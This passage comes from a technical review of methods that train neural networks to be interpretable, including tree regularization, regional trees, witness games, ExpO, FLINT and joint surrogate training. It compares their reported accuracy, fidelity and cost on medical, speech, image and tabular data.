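The experiments compared tree regularization with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the absolute values of the weights) and L2 (based on their squares). Wu and colleagues trained the same network with each penalty at many strengths. They then fitted a tree to every network and compared networks whose trees had similar average path lengths. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

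The simplest test used 500 points in a square, labelled by whether they lay above a parabola, with 10% of the labels near the curve flipped. As the L1 and L2 penalties grew, the network's boundary became nearly straight. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, the only kind possible for a tree that tests one feature at a time. At average path lengths below 5, the networks trained with the tree penalty had the highest AUC.

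The other tests used sequences and a recurrent network called a GRU, which carries information from one time step to the next. The synthetic data had 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. Seven features came from a "signal" process that moved between five hidden states, and the other seven were noise. The correct label was 1 only when the signal process was in its first state and the first feature was on.

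With a strong penalty, the tree predicted 1 when features 1 and 4 were on and feature 5 was off. This is close to the true rule, because feature 5 is never on in the first state, but it isn't identical, because another state can produce the same readings. Tree-regularized networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 at an average path length of 10, whereas L1- and L2-regularized networks needed an average path length of more than 25.

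On real data, Wu and colleagues reported these advantages:

| Task | Data | Gain in AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 11,786 intensive-care patients, 35 readings an hour | 0.05–0.10 | 2–10 |
| HIV: dangerously low immune-cell count | 53,236 patients, 40 features per interval of 4–6 months | 0.03–0.15 | 10–15 |
| HIV: failure to take medication as directed | same patients | 0.03–0.05 | 19–25 |
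| Speech: "stop" consonants such as b and g | 630 speakers, 6,303 sentences, 26 sound features | 0.05–0.10 | 20–30 |

For HIV medication, every method was poor at shorter path lengths. The sepsis test set was also small, with 294 patients.

### Small networks and standalone trees

A developer has simpler options than a penalty, such as training a tree directly on the data or using a smaller network. The appendix of *Beyond Sparsity* has figures for both. For speech they include:

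| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.775 | 23.5 |
| Tree trained directly on the data | 0.867 | 59.2 |
| GRU with 75 units, no penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| GRU with 75 units, $\lambda=10$ | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| GRU with 75 units, $\lambda=500$ | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| GRU with 75 units, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| GRU with 5 units, no penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 |
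| GRU with 1 unit, no penalty | 0.917 | 42.6 |

The main result in the method's favour is at $\lambda=500$, where the penalised network was more accurate than the standalone tree and a tree half as long could describe it. But small networks achieved part of this gain without any penalty. The five-unit GRU was more accurate than the large GRU at $\lambda=10$, and describing it took fewer than three extra tests. The small networks failed to match the penalised network's accuracy only at path lengths well below 40.

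The sepsis results are less favourable. The path lengths in the appendix are totals over all five outcomes. A GRU with five units and no penalty predicted the need for mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.880 and a total path length of 45. A GRU with 100 units and $\lambda=2{,}000$, the strength Wu and colleagues used for the trees they showed to a clinician, did worse on both measures, with an AUC of 0.834 and a total of 48. At $\lambda=5{,}000$, the total fell to 26 but the AUC fell to 0.675, whereas plain logistic regression scored 0.824 with a total of 32.

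The penalty did better on the HIV data. For predicting death, a standalone tree scored 0.760 with a total path length of 62, a five-unit GRU scored 0.681 with 58, and a 100-unit GRU trained with the penalty at $\lambda=2{,}000$ scored 0.817 with 50. Training with the penalty can therefore produce networks that are hard to get by other means, but it doesn't always. Comparing the penalty only with L1 and L2 makes it look stronger than it is, because those penalties weren't designed to produce short trees.

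Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid of a GRU and a hidden Markov model, which sorts each time step into one of a fixed number of states and is easier to inspect. The GRU only corrected the Markov model's errors, and the tree penalty applied only to the GRU. On speech, a hybrid with 25 Markov states and 50 GRU units scored 0.929 with an average path length of 10. The Markov model alone scored about 0.91, so a short tree for the correction added a little accuracy. But the tree explains only the correction, so a reader also has to understand the 25 states to understand the whole model.

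### Fidelity, stability and training time

On held-out data, the trees' fidelity ranged from 0.81 for in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients to 0.93 for several other medical outcomes. For speech it was 0.85. The usefulness of a tree with a fidelity of 0.81 depends on where its errors fall, and fidelity doesn't measure that.

Some disagreement was probably unavoidable, because each tree sees the readings from only one time step, while the GRU also uses information from earlier steps. A tree cannot reproduce a prediction that depends on a patient's history. Wu and colleagues argue that perfect agreement would be undesirable anyway, because the network should be able to do something more complicated on hard cases. They suggest comparing the two predictions each time and taking extra care when they differ. This takes little computation, but it requires running both the network and the tree.

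Wu and colleagues report fidelity only for penalised networks, so we can't tell from these figures how much the penalty raised it. On one sepsis task, however, they found that the tree's performance came closer to the network's as the penalty grew.

To test stability between training runs, Wu and colleagues trained ten networks on the synthetic sequences from different starting weights. With a strong penalty (they give $\lambda$ as 7,000 in one place and 1,000 in another), seven runs produced trees with identical structure. Two more trees had the same tests plus a few others. The remaining tree starts with a different feature, which is pure noise, though Wu and colleagues describe all three exceptions as close relatives of the common tree. With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. The synthetic task is a favourable test because it has a short rule to find. Wu and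 colleagues report similar stability on the sepsis data but give no count.

Training takes longer with the tree penalty. On speech, an epoch took 3,977 seconds, including the time to retrain the estimator, compared with 2,116 seconds with an L2 penalty. Retraining the estimator only once every 25 epochs lowers the average to 2,191 seconds. Wu and colleagues put the training time at less than twice that of L2, but on the sepsis data an epoch with retraining took nearly two and a half times as long as one with the unpenalised GRU (2,015 seconds against 822).

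### One tree for each region

For some tasks, no single short tree is good enough. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a network to behave like a short tree in each of several regions, which experts define in advance. For example, intensive-care doctors don't expect the same treatment rules to apply to patients at different levels of risk, and a bank might consider new and existing customers separately. A single network with one set of weights still covers all the regions.

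The obvious penalty, the sum of the regions' average path lengths, tends to make training give up accuracy in the small or simple region. Suppose new customers make up 5% of a bank's applicants and need three tests on average, while existing customers need six, for a sum of nine. If the network refused every new customer, their tree would need no tests and the sum would fall to six, with errors on at most 5% of applicants. Cutting the existing customers' average from six tests to three would lower the sum by the same amount but could cause far more errors. Wu and colleagues saw this problem in a toy example with two regions, where the network ended up giving the same answer throughout one of them.

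They therefore penalise only the most complex region:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(\theta)=\max_{r}\ \Omega_r(\theta),$$

where $\Omega_r$ is the average path length in region $r$. Refusing every new customer now gains nothing, because the maximum stays at six.

A plain maximum trains slowly because it penalizes only one region at each step. While training simplifies that region, another grows more complex to improve accuracy, and the roles then reverse. Networks took around 900 epochs to converge, nine times as long as with other penalties. Softmax, the usual smooth substitute for a maximum, gives every region some weight, and in practice it over-simplified the easy regions much as the sum had.

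The solution was *sparsemax*, a function that turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to one but can set some of them to exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every path length and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_r=\max(\hat\Omega_r-\tau,\,0),\qquad\text{with }\tau\text{ chosen so that }\sum_r p_r=1.$$

If three regions have path lengths of 6.0, 5.6 and 3.0, sparsemax uses a threshold of 5.3 and gives them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The penalty then applies to the two most complex regions but not to the simple one. Softmax would give weights of about 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. Sparsemax has a gradient almost everywhere, and training with it took about as many epochs as training with other penalties.

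Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with five rectangles side by side, three shifted down and two shifted up. The network had to learn the outline from 250 points, 5% of them mislabelled.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length over the five regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One global tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Sparsemax over regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

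The regional penalties had an advantage here because their regions were the five rectangles themselves, which provided part of the answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard using such prior knowledge as the purpose of the method. For four public datasets with no predefined regions, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the data into five groups. The regional penalty still gave the most accurate networks at short path lengths, and the trees had fidelities of 0.88 to 0.91. But readers may not be able to make sense of clusters found by an algorithm, and Wu and colleagues call it essential that people understand the regions, since otherwise they can't tell which tree applies.

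### Regional trees for sepsis and HIV

For the sepsis data, physicians suggested defining the regions either by three ranges of the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, or by the five kinds of intensive-care unit. The network predicted which patients would receive treatments such as ventilation, sedation or drugs that raise blood pressure. Wu and colleagues found that a penalty on one global tree often left the network about as complex as one trained without a penalty. In other cases it reduced accuracy and still left a long tree. The regional penalty gave a better compromise between accuracy and simplicity for every treatment they plotted.

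The trees for different regions could differ greatly. In one network, the tree for patients with high SOFA scores predicted ventilation with a single test, which checked whether their score on a consciousness scale was below about 13. For patients with low scores, the tree applied up to three tests to their oxygen supply and blood oxygen. About 52% of these cases stopped after one test, 26% after two and 21% after three, for an average path length of about 1.7, as in the loan example. A single tree for both groups would have had to either combine these rules, making it longer, or leave some of them out.

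For HIV, the regions were four ranges of the patient's initial immune-cell count. The regional penalty again gave more accurate predictions and simpler trees than the alternatives for the outcomes Wu and colleagues show. The trees for predicting death included more drugs when the patient's initial immunity was low. An HIV physician considered this consistent with the more aggressive treatment such patients need.

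Each region needs its own estimator, and a region has less data than the whole, so small changes to the network can change its path length a lot. Wu and colleagues made several changes to keep the estimators accurate:

- They created extra training examples by taking random mixtures of the network's recent weights, which stay closer to its current state than purely random weights do. The estimator's mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.015.
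- They fixed the random choices in the tree-fitting program, which otherwise could produce different trees for the same network. In a separate comparison, this cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024.
- They pruned branches that made no difference to the tree's accuracy.
- They kept the learning rate low, because with large steps the network swung between high and low path lengths faster than the estimators could follow.

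Training a feedforward network on the sepsis data took 2.4 seconds per epoch with L2 regularization, 5.9 with one global tree and 6.6 with regional trees. Retraining the estimators added about 21 seconds each time for the global version and 40 for the regional one.

### Limits of the method

The biggest obstacle is scale. The estimator takes every weight of the main network as input, and Wu and colleagues say their techniques are sufficient for networks with hundreds of units. A model with a billion weights would need an estimator with a billion inputs and, with 25 hidden units, 25 billion weights. Each of the estimator's training examples would also require running the model on the whole reference dataset and fitting a new tree.

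It's also unclear how reliable the method is. In the regional paper, Wu and colleagues write that even with one global tree, the estimator's accuracy was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often found different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". In the later journal article, they say they see no high variance across runs and cite the synthetic trees. The improvements to the estimators may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues concede that the method lacks the theoretical guarantees of L1 and L2 because it depends on an estimator that can be wrong, although frequent retraining lets the estimator recover from its errors.

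Some penalised networks also remain too complicated for a person to simulate. Wu and colleagues think a person may be able to follow a tree with an average path length of up to 10, but that this becomes extremely difficult, if not impossible, beyond 20. On speech, they could only reduce the path length from about 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy.

The tree's inputs must also mean something to people. A short tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels explains very little. Wu and colleagues worked with two small image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They divided each picture into boxes of several sizes and fitted the tree to the average brightness of each box, while the network still used pixels. At low and medium path lengths, the tree-regularized networks were more accurate than the alternatives, especially on Fashion-MNIST. A reader can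 see which parts of the picture the tree uses, but a test such as "this box is darker than average" doesn't identify a recognizable feature, such as the heel of a shoe. Wu and colleagues expect that simple boxes won't be enough for richer images and that speech would need entirely different features.

### Doing without the estimator

*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies the tree penalty to a network that predicts whether a power grid will remain stable after a disturbance. It replaces the ordinary tree with one that uses expert knowledge and nonlinear formulas, but keeps the original design's second network, which predicts the tree's average depth from the first network's weights.

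Other researchers avoid the estimator by making the tree itself the model. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) uses gradient descent to train a decision tree, including the feature and threshold at every test. Standard algorithms choose tests one at a time from the top down and never revise them, whereas GradTree adjusts all the tests together. Yes-or-no tests have no useful gradient, so GradTree uses a *straight-through operator*, which makes predictions with the hard decisions but treats them as smooth in the backward calculation. GradTree did better than existing tree-learning methods on two-class benchmarks and was competitive on those with more classes. Fidelity isn't a concern without a separate network, but nothing handles the cases that a small tree gets wrong. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the method to ensembles of trees,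 giving up some interpretability for better performance.

As a compromise, a developer can train a soft tree, which sends each input down both branches of every test with different weights. The whole tree then has a gradient, so the developer can penalise its complexity directly. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses a soft tree to plan bridge maintenance. Each test starts as a weighted sum of many features, and an L1 penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero. After training, the method converts the soft tree into one with hard yes-or-no tests. Tests with only one feature left become ordinary decision-tree tests, and pruning removes tests with no features left and branches whose conditions contradict each other.

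For images, *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) adds a penalty that makes each prediction depend mainly on a few leaves. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the penalty raised the paper's measure of how much predictions depend on a few leaves from 0.10 to 0.85 for trees with 16 leaves, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6%. With 256 leaves, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1%. The penalty therefore did little harm to accuracy, but the trees were far less accurate than ordinary image networks.

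A differentiable penalty can also reduce the number of trees. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) starts with a neural ensemble of 500 trees and multiplies the weights of each tree by a learned factor. An ordinary squared penalty on both the weights and the factor then removes whole trees without an estimator. On a wine quality dataset, fewer than five trees gave almost the same error as all 500. The penalty doesn't limit the depth of each tree, so a reader may still have to follow long paths, but the result suggests that much of a model's complexity can be unnecessary.

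*TreePIN²* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with a tree and turning it into a network. A test such as "is debt above 40%?" becomes a pair of smooth units,

$$q_0=\sigma(\alpha(\tau-x)),\qquad q_1=\sigma(\alpha(x-\tau)),$$

where $x$ is the debt, $\tau$ is the threshold of 40, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. At a debt of exactly 40%, both units output one half. Further layers combine the units along each branch, so the network starts out behaving much like the tree. Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights, and a unit that began by testing debt alone can come to depend on income as well. Nothing in this design keeps the network close to its original tree, so a developer who wanted to use that tree as an explanation would have to measure its fidelity again after training.

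## Can a model and its explanation be trained together?

Tree regularization penalises a network for the length of the tree that describes it, and it needs a second network to estimate that length. A developer can instead choose the form of the explanation in advance, such as a linear formula. During training, the developer fits an explanation of that form to the network and penalises the network wherever the two disagree, so each is adjusted to match the other. A single linear formula rarely fits a whole network well, so the earliest of these methods required agreement only within groups of similar inputs.

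### A predictor and its witnesses

*Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a cooperative game between a *predictor* $f$, which is an ordinary network, and a set of *witnesses* $g$, which are simple models such as linear formulas or small trees. Each training input has its own neighbourhood and its own witness, which imitates the predictor in that neighbourhood. For the loan network, an applicant's neighbourhood might be the 50 past applicants most like her, and her witness would be the linear formula that best fits the network's scores for those 50.

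The witness for input $x_i$ is

$$\hat g_{x_i}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in N_i}d\bigl(f(x_j),g(x_j)\bigr),$$

where $N_i$ is the neighbourhood, $n_i$ is the number of inputs in it, $\mathcal G$ is the family of simple models, and $d$ measures the gap between two outputs. In the *symmetric* game, the predictor minimises its task loss plus the same average gap:

$$\sum_i\Bigl[\mathcal L(f(x_i),y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n_i}\sum_{j\in N_i}d\bigl(f(x_j),\hat g_{x_i}(x_j)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

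An applicant belongs to the neighbourhoods of many others, so the symmetric game pulls her score towards many witnesses at once, and these may conflict. In the *asymmetric* game, each witness still fits its whole neighbourhood, but the penalty on the predictor counts only the gap at the centre:

$$\sum_i\bigl[\mathcal L(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,d\bigl(f(x_i),\hat g_{x_i}(x_i)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Training alternates between fitting the witnesses and updating the predictor. If both losses are squared errors and the predictor is flexible enough to produce any output, Lee and colleagues prove that the asymmetric game settles where

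$$f(x_i)=\frac{y_i+\lambda\,\hat g_{x_i}(x_i)}{1+\lambda}.$$

Each score is then a weighted average of the true outcome and the witness's value. Suppose an applicant repaid her loan ($y=1$) and her witness's value is 0.6. The network's score for her is 0.8 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.68 with $\lambda=4$.

The penalty has no effect if the neighbourhood is too small. A linear formula with $d$ coefficients can generally match any outputs at $d$ points, so the gap would be zero however erratic the network was. The neighbourhood must therefore have at least $d+1$ points. A formula for the loan network has four coefficients, counting the constant term, so it needs at least five applicants. A tree of depth $k$ has $2^k$ leaves and can put each of $2^k$ points in its own leaf, so it needs at least $2^k+1$ points, or nine for a tree of depth three. If the neighbourhood is very large, a simple model may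 fit it only if the network becomes less accurate.

Lee and colleagues tested the game on Tox21, a dataset of 7,831 molecules labelled for 12 kinds of toxicity. The predictor was a network that takes in a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. The witnesses were decision trees that test whether a molecule contains particular chemical substructures, which a chemist can read more easily than a graph. A neighbourhood consisted of molecules above a set level of chemical similarity. About 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of two or fewer, too few for the penalty to have any effect. The median neighbourhood size for the rest was 59.

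| Measure | Ordinary network | Symmetric game | Hard limit on every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's AUC on the true labels | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Witnesses' AUC on the true labels | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Agreement within neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| Agreement across the test set | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

Agreement here is the chance that a witness ranks two molecules in the same order as the network. The symmetric game raised agreement without reducing accuracy. The last column shows a stricter version that keeps every neighbourhood's gap within a fixed limit. It reduced accuracy a lot and barely increased agreement further.

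The median neighbourhood allowed a tree of depth five, which is a lot to read for one molecule. When Lee and colleagues made the trees up to three levels shallower, agreement for the jointly trained network was still 0.958 across the test set, higher than for the ordinary network with full-depth trees. In their illustrated example, the ordinary network's tree split off one molecule at a time, while the jointly trained network's tree was shallower and more balanced.

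These explanations are local. A single ordinary tree trained on the Tox21 labels had an AUC of only 0.617, so the witnesses did well because there were so many of them. To explain a prediction for a new molecule, a chemist must collect its neighbours, run the network on them and fit another tree.

### Penalising the error of a fitted line

Molecules and time series have natural neighbourhoods, but a table of loan applicants doesn't. ExpO, the method of Plumb and colleagues, creates neighbourhoods by adding random noise. For each training input $x$, it takes four steps:

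1. Draw $m$ points $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ around $x$. (Plumb and colleagues used noise of half a standard deviation in every feature.)
2. Run the network on these points.
3. Fit a linear formula to the outputs by least squares.
4. Add the formula's mean squared error to the loss.

In symbols, the penalty is

$$R(f,x)=\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\bigr)^2.$$

Least squares has an exact solution that gradients can pass through, so ExpO does not need to alternate between two players. Its penalty is zero wherever the network is locally linear, no matter how steep the slope, unlike penalties that only make a network smoother. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties had very little effect on how well local explanations fitted the network.

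As in Lee's game, the number of points $m$ must exceed the number of coefficients. The computation needed for the fit grows with the cube of the number of features. The one-feature variant fits a line along a single random feature, so its computation grows only with $m$. On a dataset of songs with 90 features, it made each training step about twice as fast. But it cannot detect interactions between features. The function $x_1x_2$ is a straight line in either feature when the other stays fixed, so the variant would not penalise it, although no linear formula describes it well.

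Plumb and colleagues then ran LIME on test inputs and measured the mean squared difference between the outputs of LIME's formula and the network near each input. They scaled the outputs to a variance of 1, so a model that always predicted the average would have a prediction error of about 1.

| Dataset | Features | Prediction error, ordinary → ExpO | Gap between LIME and network, ordinary → ExpO |
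|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 7 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 |
| Bike rentals | 14 | 0.001 → 0.000002 | 0.0012 → 0.00004 |
| Housing | 11 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
| Music | 69 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 90 | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

The gap shrank on every dataset, while prediction error barely rose on one and fell on the others. The one-feature variant usually helped less. It halved the gap to 0.058 on the songs data, and its prediction error on the communities data was 0.55, higher than the ordinary network's.

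The hospital dataset covers 9,104 patients, and the task was to predict which died in hospital. Plumb and colleagues report accuracies of 83.0% for the ordinary network, 83.4% with ExpO and 82.0% with the one-feature variant. For one of the network's two outputs, the gap fell from 0.182 to 0.051 with ExpO and to 0.085 with the variant. In a separate user study, people also found the explanations more useful.

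The explanations are still local, and LIME still has to run for each one. The improvement also depends on the type of explainer. Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME explains small decision trees badly, because a tree's output changes in steps that a line fits poorly. A network trained to resemble a short tree may therefore be hard to describe with LIME, even if a tree describes it easily.

### An interpreter that reads hidden layers

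Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, train an image classifier together with a single *interpreter* that covers all inputs. They call the method FLINT. The interpreter doesn't work from the image directly. A small network takes the activations of one or two late hidden layers of the predictor and computes a list of non-negative numbers $\Phi(x)=(\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_J(x))$. Each number, or *attribute*, is meant to measure how strongly some visual pattern is present, such as a long sleeve. A linear classifier then turns the attributes into class probabilities:

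$$g(x)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W^{\top}\Phi(x)\bigr).$$

The predictor and interpreter share one loss,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{of}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{if}}+\delta\,\mathcal L_{\text{cd}},$$

with these terms:

- $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictor's ordinary classification loss.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{of}}$, for fidelity to the output, is large when the interpreter's class probabilities differ from the predictor's.
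- $\mathcal L_{\text{if}}$, for fidelity to the input, is the error of a third network that tries to redraw the image from the attributes alone. Without this term, the images that most activated an attribute often had no visible pattern in common.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{cd}}$, for conciseness and diversity, uses entropy, which measures how evenly activity is spread over the attributes. It favours low entropy for each image, so that few attributes are active, and high entropy for the average over many images, so that different images use different attributes. It also includes an L1 penalty on the attributes.

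The contribution of attribute $j$ to a prediction of class $c$ is $\phi_j(x)\,w_{j,c}$, and its relevance is that contribution divided by the largest one. If a sleeve attribute contributes 3.0 to the class "coat" and a collar attribute contributes 0.6, their relevances are 1 and 0.2. The global explanation lists the attributes with high average relevance for each class. On QuickDraw, a dataset of sketches, with ten classes and 24 attributes, only 24 of the 240 possible attribute-class pairs had an average relevance above 0.2.

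Parekh and colleagues also fitted the same kind of interpreter to an ordinary trained network, which they left unchanged. This comparison is the most informative because it isolates the effect of joint training.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: joint predictor | Accuracy: joint interpreter | Fidelity: trained jointly | Fidelity: fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
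| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Joint training barely reduced the predictor's performance, but it clearly improved fidelity only on CIFAR-10. That comparison isn't quite equal, because Parekh and colleagues gave output fidelity half as much weight when they fitted the interpreter after training the predictor. On Fashion-MNIST, the interpreter fitted afterwards had higher fidelity.

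Much of FLINT's fidelity probably comes from its access to the predictor's hidden layers. On QuickDraw, fidelity was 78% when the interpreter used the ninth convolutional layer, 86% with the thirteenth and 96% with the sixteenth. By the last layers, the network has largely determined the class, so an interpreter that starts there can easily match its prediction but may have little left to explain. When Parekh and colleagues used the output of the final block, usually a single attribute was active for each image and each attribute belonged to a single class, so the attributes amounted to another set of class labels. Networks that learn to select their own inputs have a related problem, since the selection itself can encode the answer.

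Fidelity also depends on how many attributes the explanation uses, and more attributes give the reader more to study. On QuickDraw, fidelity was 19.5% with four attributes, 57.6% with eight and about 91% with 24. Parekh and colleagues used 180 attributes for a dataset of 200 bird species and reached 80%.

The attributes have no names, so a developer works out what each one detects by looking at the training images that activate it most, and at versions of those images that an optimisation program has altered to activate it even more. Parekh and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten attributes, deliberately made four of them wrong, and showed them to 20 people, most of whom had technical degrees. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7% of the time.

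FLINT's global explanation is ready after training, once someone has inspected the attributes. A local explanation, which scores the attributes for one image, takes a single pass through the interpreter, which in the larger models has about a twentieth as many parameters as the predictor. Showing where an attribute appears in an image takes 300 optimisation steps. Training took about 10% longer for the larger networks and about twice as long for the small one used on MNIST.

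Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that complete faithfulness isn't guaranteed, because the interpreter doesn't use the predictor's final layers. They suggest that developers who need a guarantee could use the interpreter to make the decisions. This would lower accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on QuickDraw and 3.7 on Fashion-MNIST.

### A network and a tree that share a loss

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation*, apply joint training to software defects. Their predictor is a convolutional network that estimates whether a piece of code is defective from measurements such as its length and complexity. Their interpreter is a soft decision tree of depth four. The combined loss is

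$$L=\alpha\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\beta\sum_i\bigl(g(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda L_{\text{of}}+\gamma L_{\text{fef}}.$$

The first two terms are the errors of the network and the tree on the true outcomes. $L_{\text{of}}$ measures the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, and $L_{\text{fef}}$ measures the difference between the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed. Xu and colleagues set the four weights to 1.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8.

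The second term separates this method from tree regularization and FLINT, whose explainers learn only from the network and the inputs. Here the tree also learns from the true outcomes, so it can improve by correcting the network's mistakes. That is good if the tree is used as a standalone predictor, but a tree meant to describe the network should reproduce those mistakes.

On average over 20 datasets, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of cases, compared with 71.7% for LIME. With joint training, the network's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.672 to 0.771, and its AUC from 0.708 to 0.742. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the agreement terms, which they think help the network learn more general patterns.

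These averages need some caution. For four of the datasets, the published results for the jointly trained network are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Without those four, joint training still raises the F-measure from 0.680 to 0.748 and the AUC from 0.720 to 0.771. The fidelity figures are harder to interpret because defects are rare in some of the data. In one dataset, only 23 of 5,589 pieces of code are defective, so a network and a tree that both classified everything as clean would agree every time and be right 99.6% of the time. On three of the smaller datasets, the tree's fidelity was below 60%.

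The explanation is global, and following a case through the tree takes very little work. Running the method repeatedly on the same case gives the same explanation each time, whereas LIME's top features overlapped by only 65% between runs. Any fixed tree would be this stable, whether or not it was right. Xu and colleagues measured the fidelity of a soft tree, in which each test is a weighted sum of all the measurements. The rules they extracted for people to read name only one measurement per test, so the rules are simpler than the tree itself.

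### Explanations that take part in the prediction

In FLINT and the defect framework, the explainer runs alongside the predictor, and their outputs can differ. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) prevents this with *ViaSHAP*, a network that outputs one contribution for each input feature and computes the prediction from these contributions. During training, ViaSHAP hides random subsets of the features. The loss requires hidden features to contribute zero and the contributions of the others to add up to the prediction the model makes from those features alone. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would produce the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. Real training only approaches the minimum, so the contributions may not be exact Shapley values, although they always produce the prediction. The explanation is local and requires no further computation.

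Hybrid models, which Vidal and Ferry review, instead divide the inputs between a set of rules and a black box. Training jointly chooses the rules and the region where they apply. A bank's rules might refuse every applicant with debt above 40% of income and leave the rest to a network. If half of the applicants exceed that limit, the model's *transparency* (the share of cases that the interpretable part decides) is 50%. For these applicants, the rule is the real reason for the decision and can be read without extra work. The other half get no explanation, so the global description is exact but incomplete.

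### Agreement through simplification

The easiest way to make a network match a linear formula is to make the network itself linear, as Lee and colleagues showed in a second experiment, on vibration measurements from machine bearings. The network forecast the next 20 readings from the previous 80, and each witness was a linear formula based on the last two readings. With a weak penalty, the forecast error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (0.0806 against 0.0814), but the gap between network and witness hardly changed. As the penalty grew, the gap fell from 0.042 to 0.011 and the error rose to 0.093. With the strongest penalty, the gap vanished and the witness stopped changing from one time step to the next, so the network had become a fixed linear formula. Its error was 0.098, 21% higher than the ordinary network's.

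Something similar may have happened with ExpO on the wine data, without the loss of accuracy. Plumb and colleagues show LIME's explanations for five wines. For the ExpO network, the coefficient of alcohol is 0.30 in all five, and the coefficient of volatile acidity is always −0.22 or −0.23. For the ordinary network, the coefficient of volatile acidity ranges from −0.10 to −0.16. Five wines are a small sample, but they suggest that one linear formula would describe the ExpO network almost everywhere. If so, the local explanations would amount to a global one, and an ordinary linear regression might predict wine quality about as well as the network.

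Simplifying a network is the purpose of these methods, so it isn't a fault in itself. The developer needs to know whether the simplified network is still better than a simple model trained directly on the data. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, include this comparison. They train a network together with one linear surrogate for the whole input space, so their explanation is global and needs no extra computation at prediction time. At each step, they first improve the surrogate's fit to the network. They then update the network using a mixture of two gradients, one for prediction error and one for disagreement with the surrogate, and choose the mixing weight $\alpha$ that minimises

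$$\bigl\lVert\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+(1-\alpha)\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{gap}}\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Unless this minimum is zero, a small enough step against the mixture reduces both errors, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed penalty weight.

| Dataset and measure | Linear model | Ordinary network | Joint network | Mean squared gap to surrogate, ordinary → joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
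| Power (error, lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 → 0.0009 |
| Housing (error, lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.014 |
| Adult (F-measure, higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 → 0.00001 |
| MAGIC (F-measure, higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 → 0.00003 |

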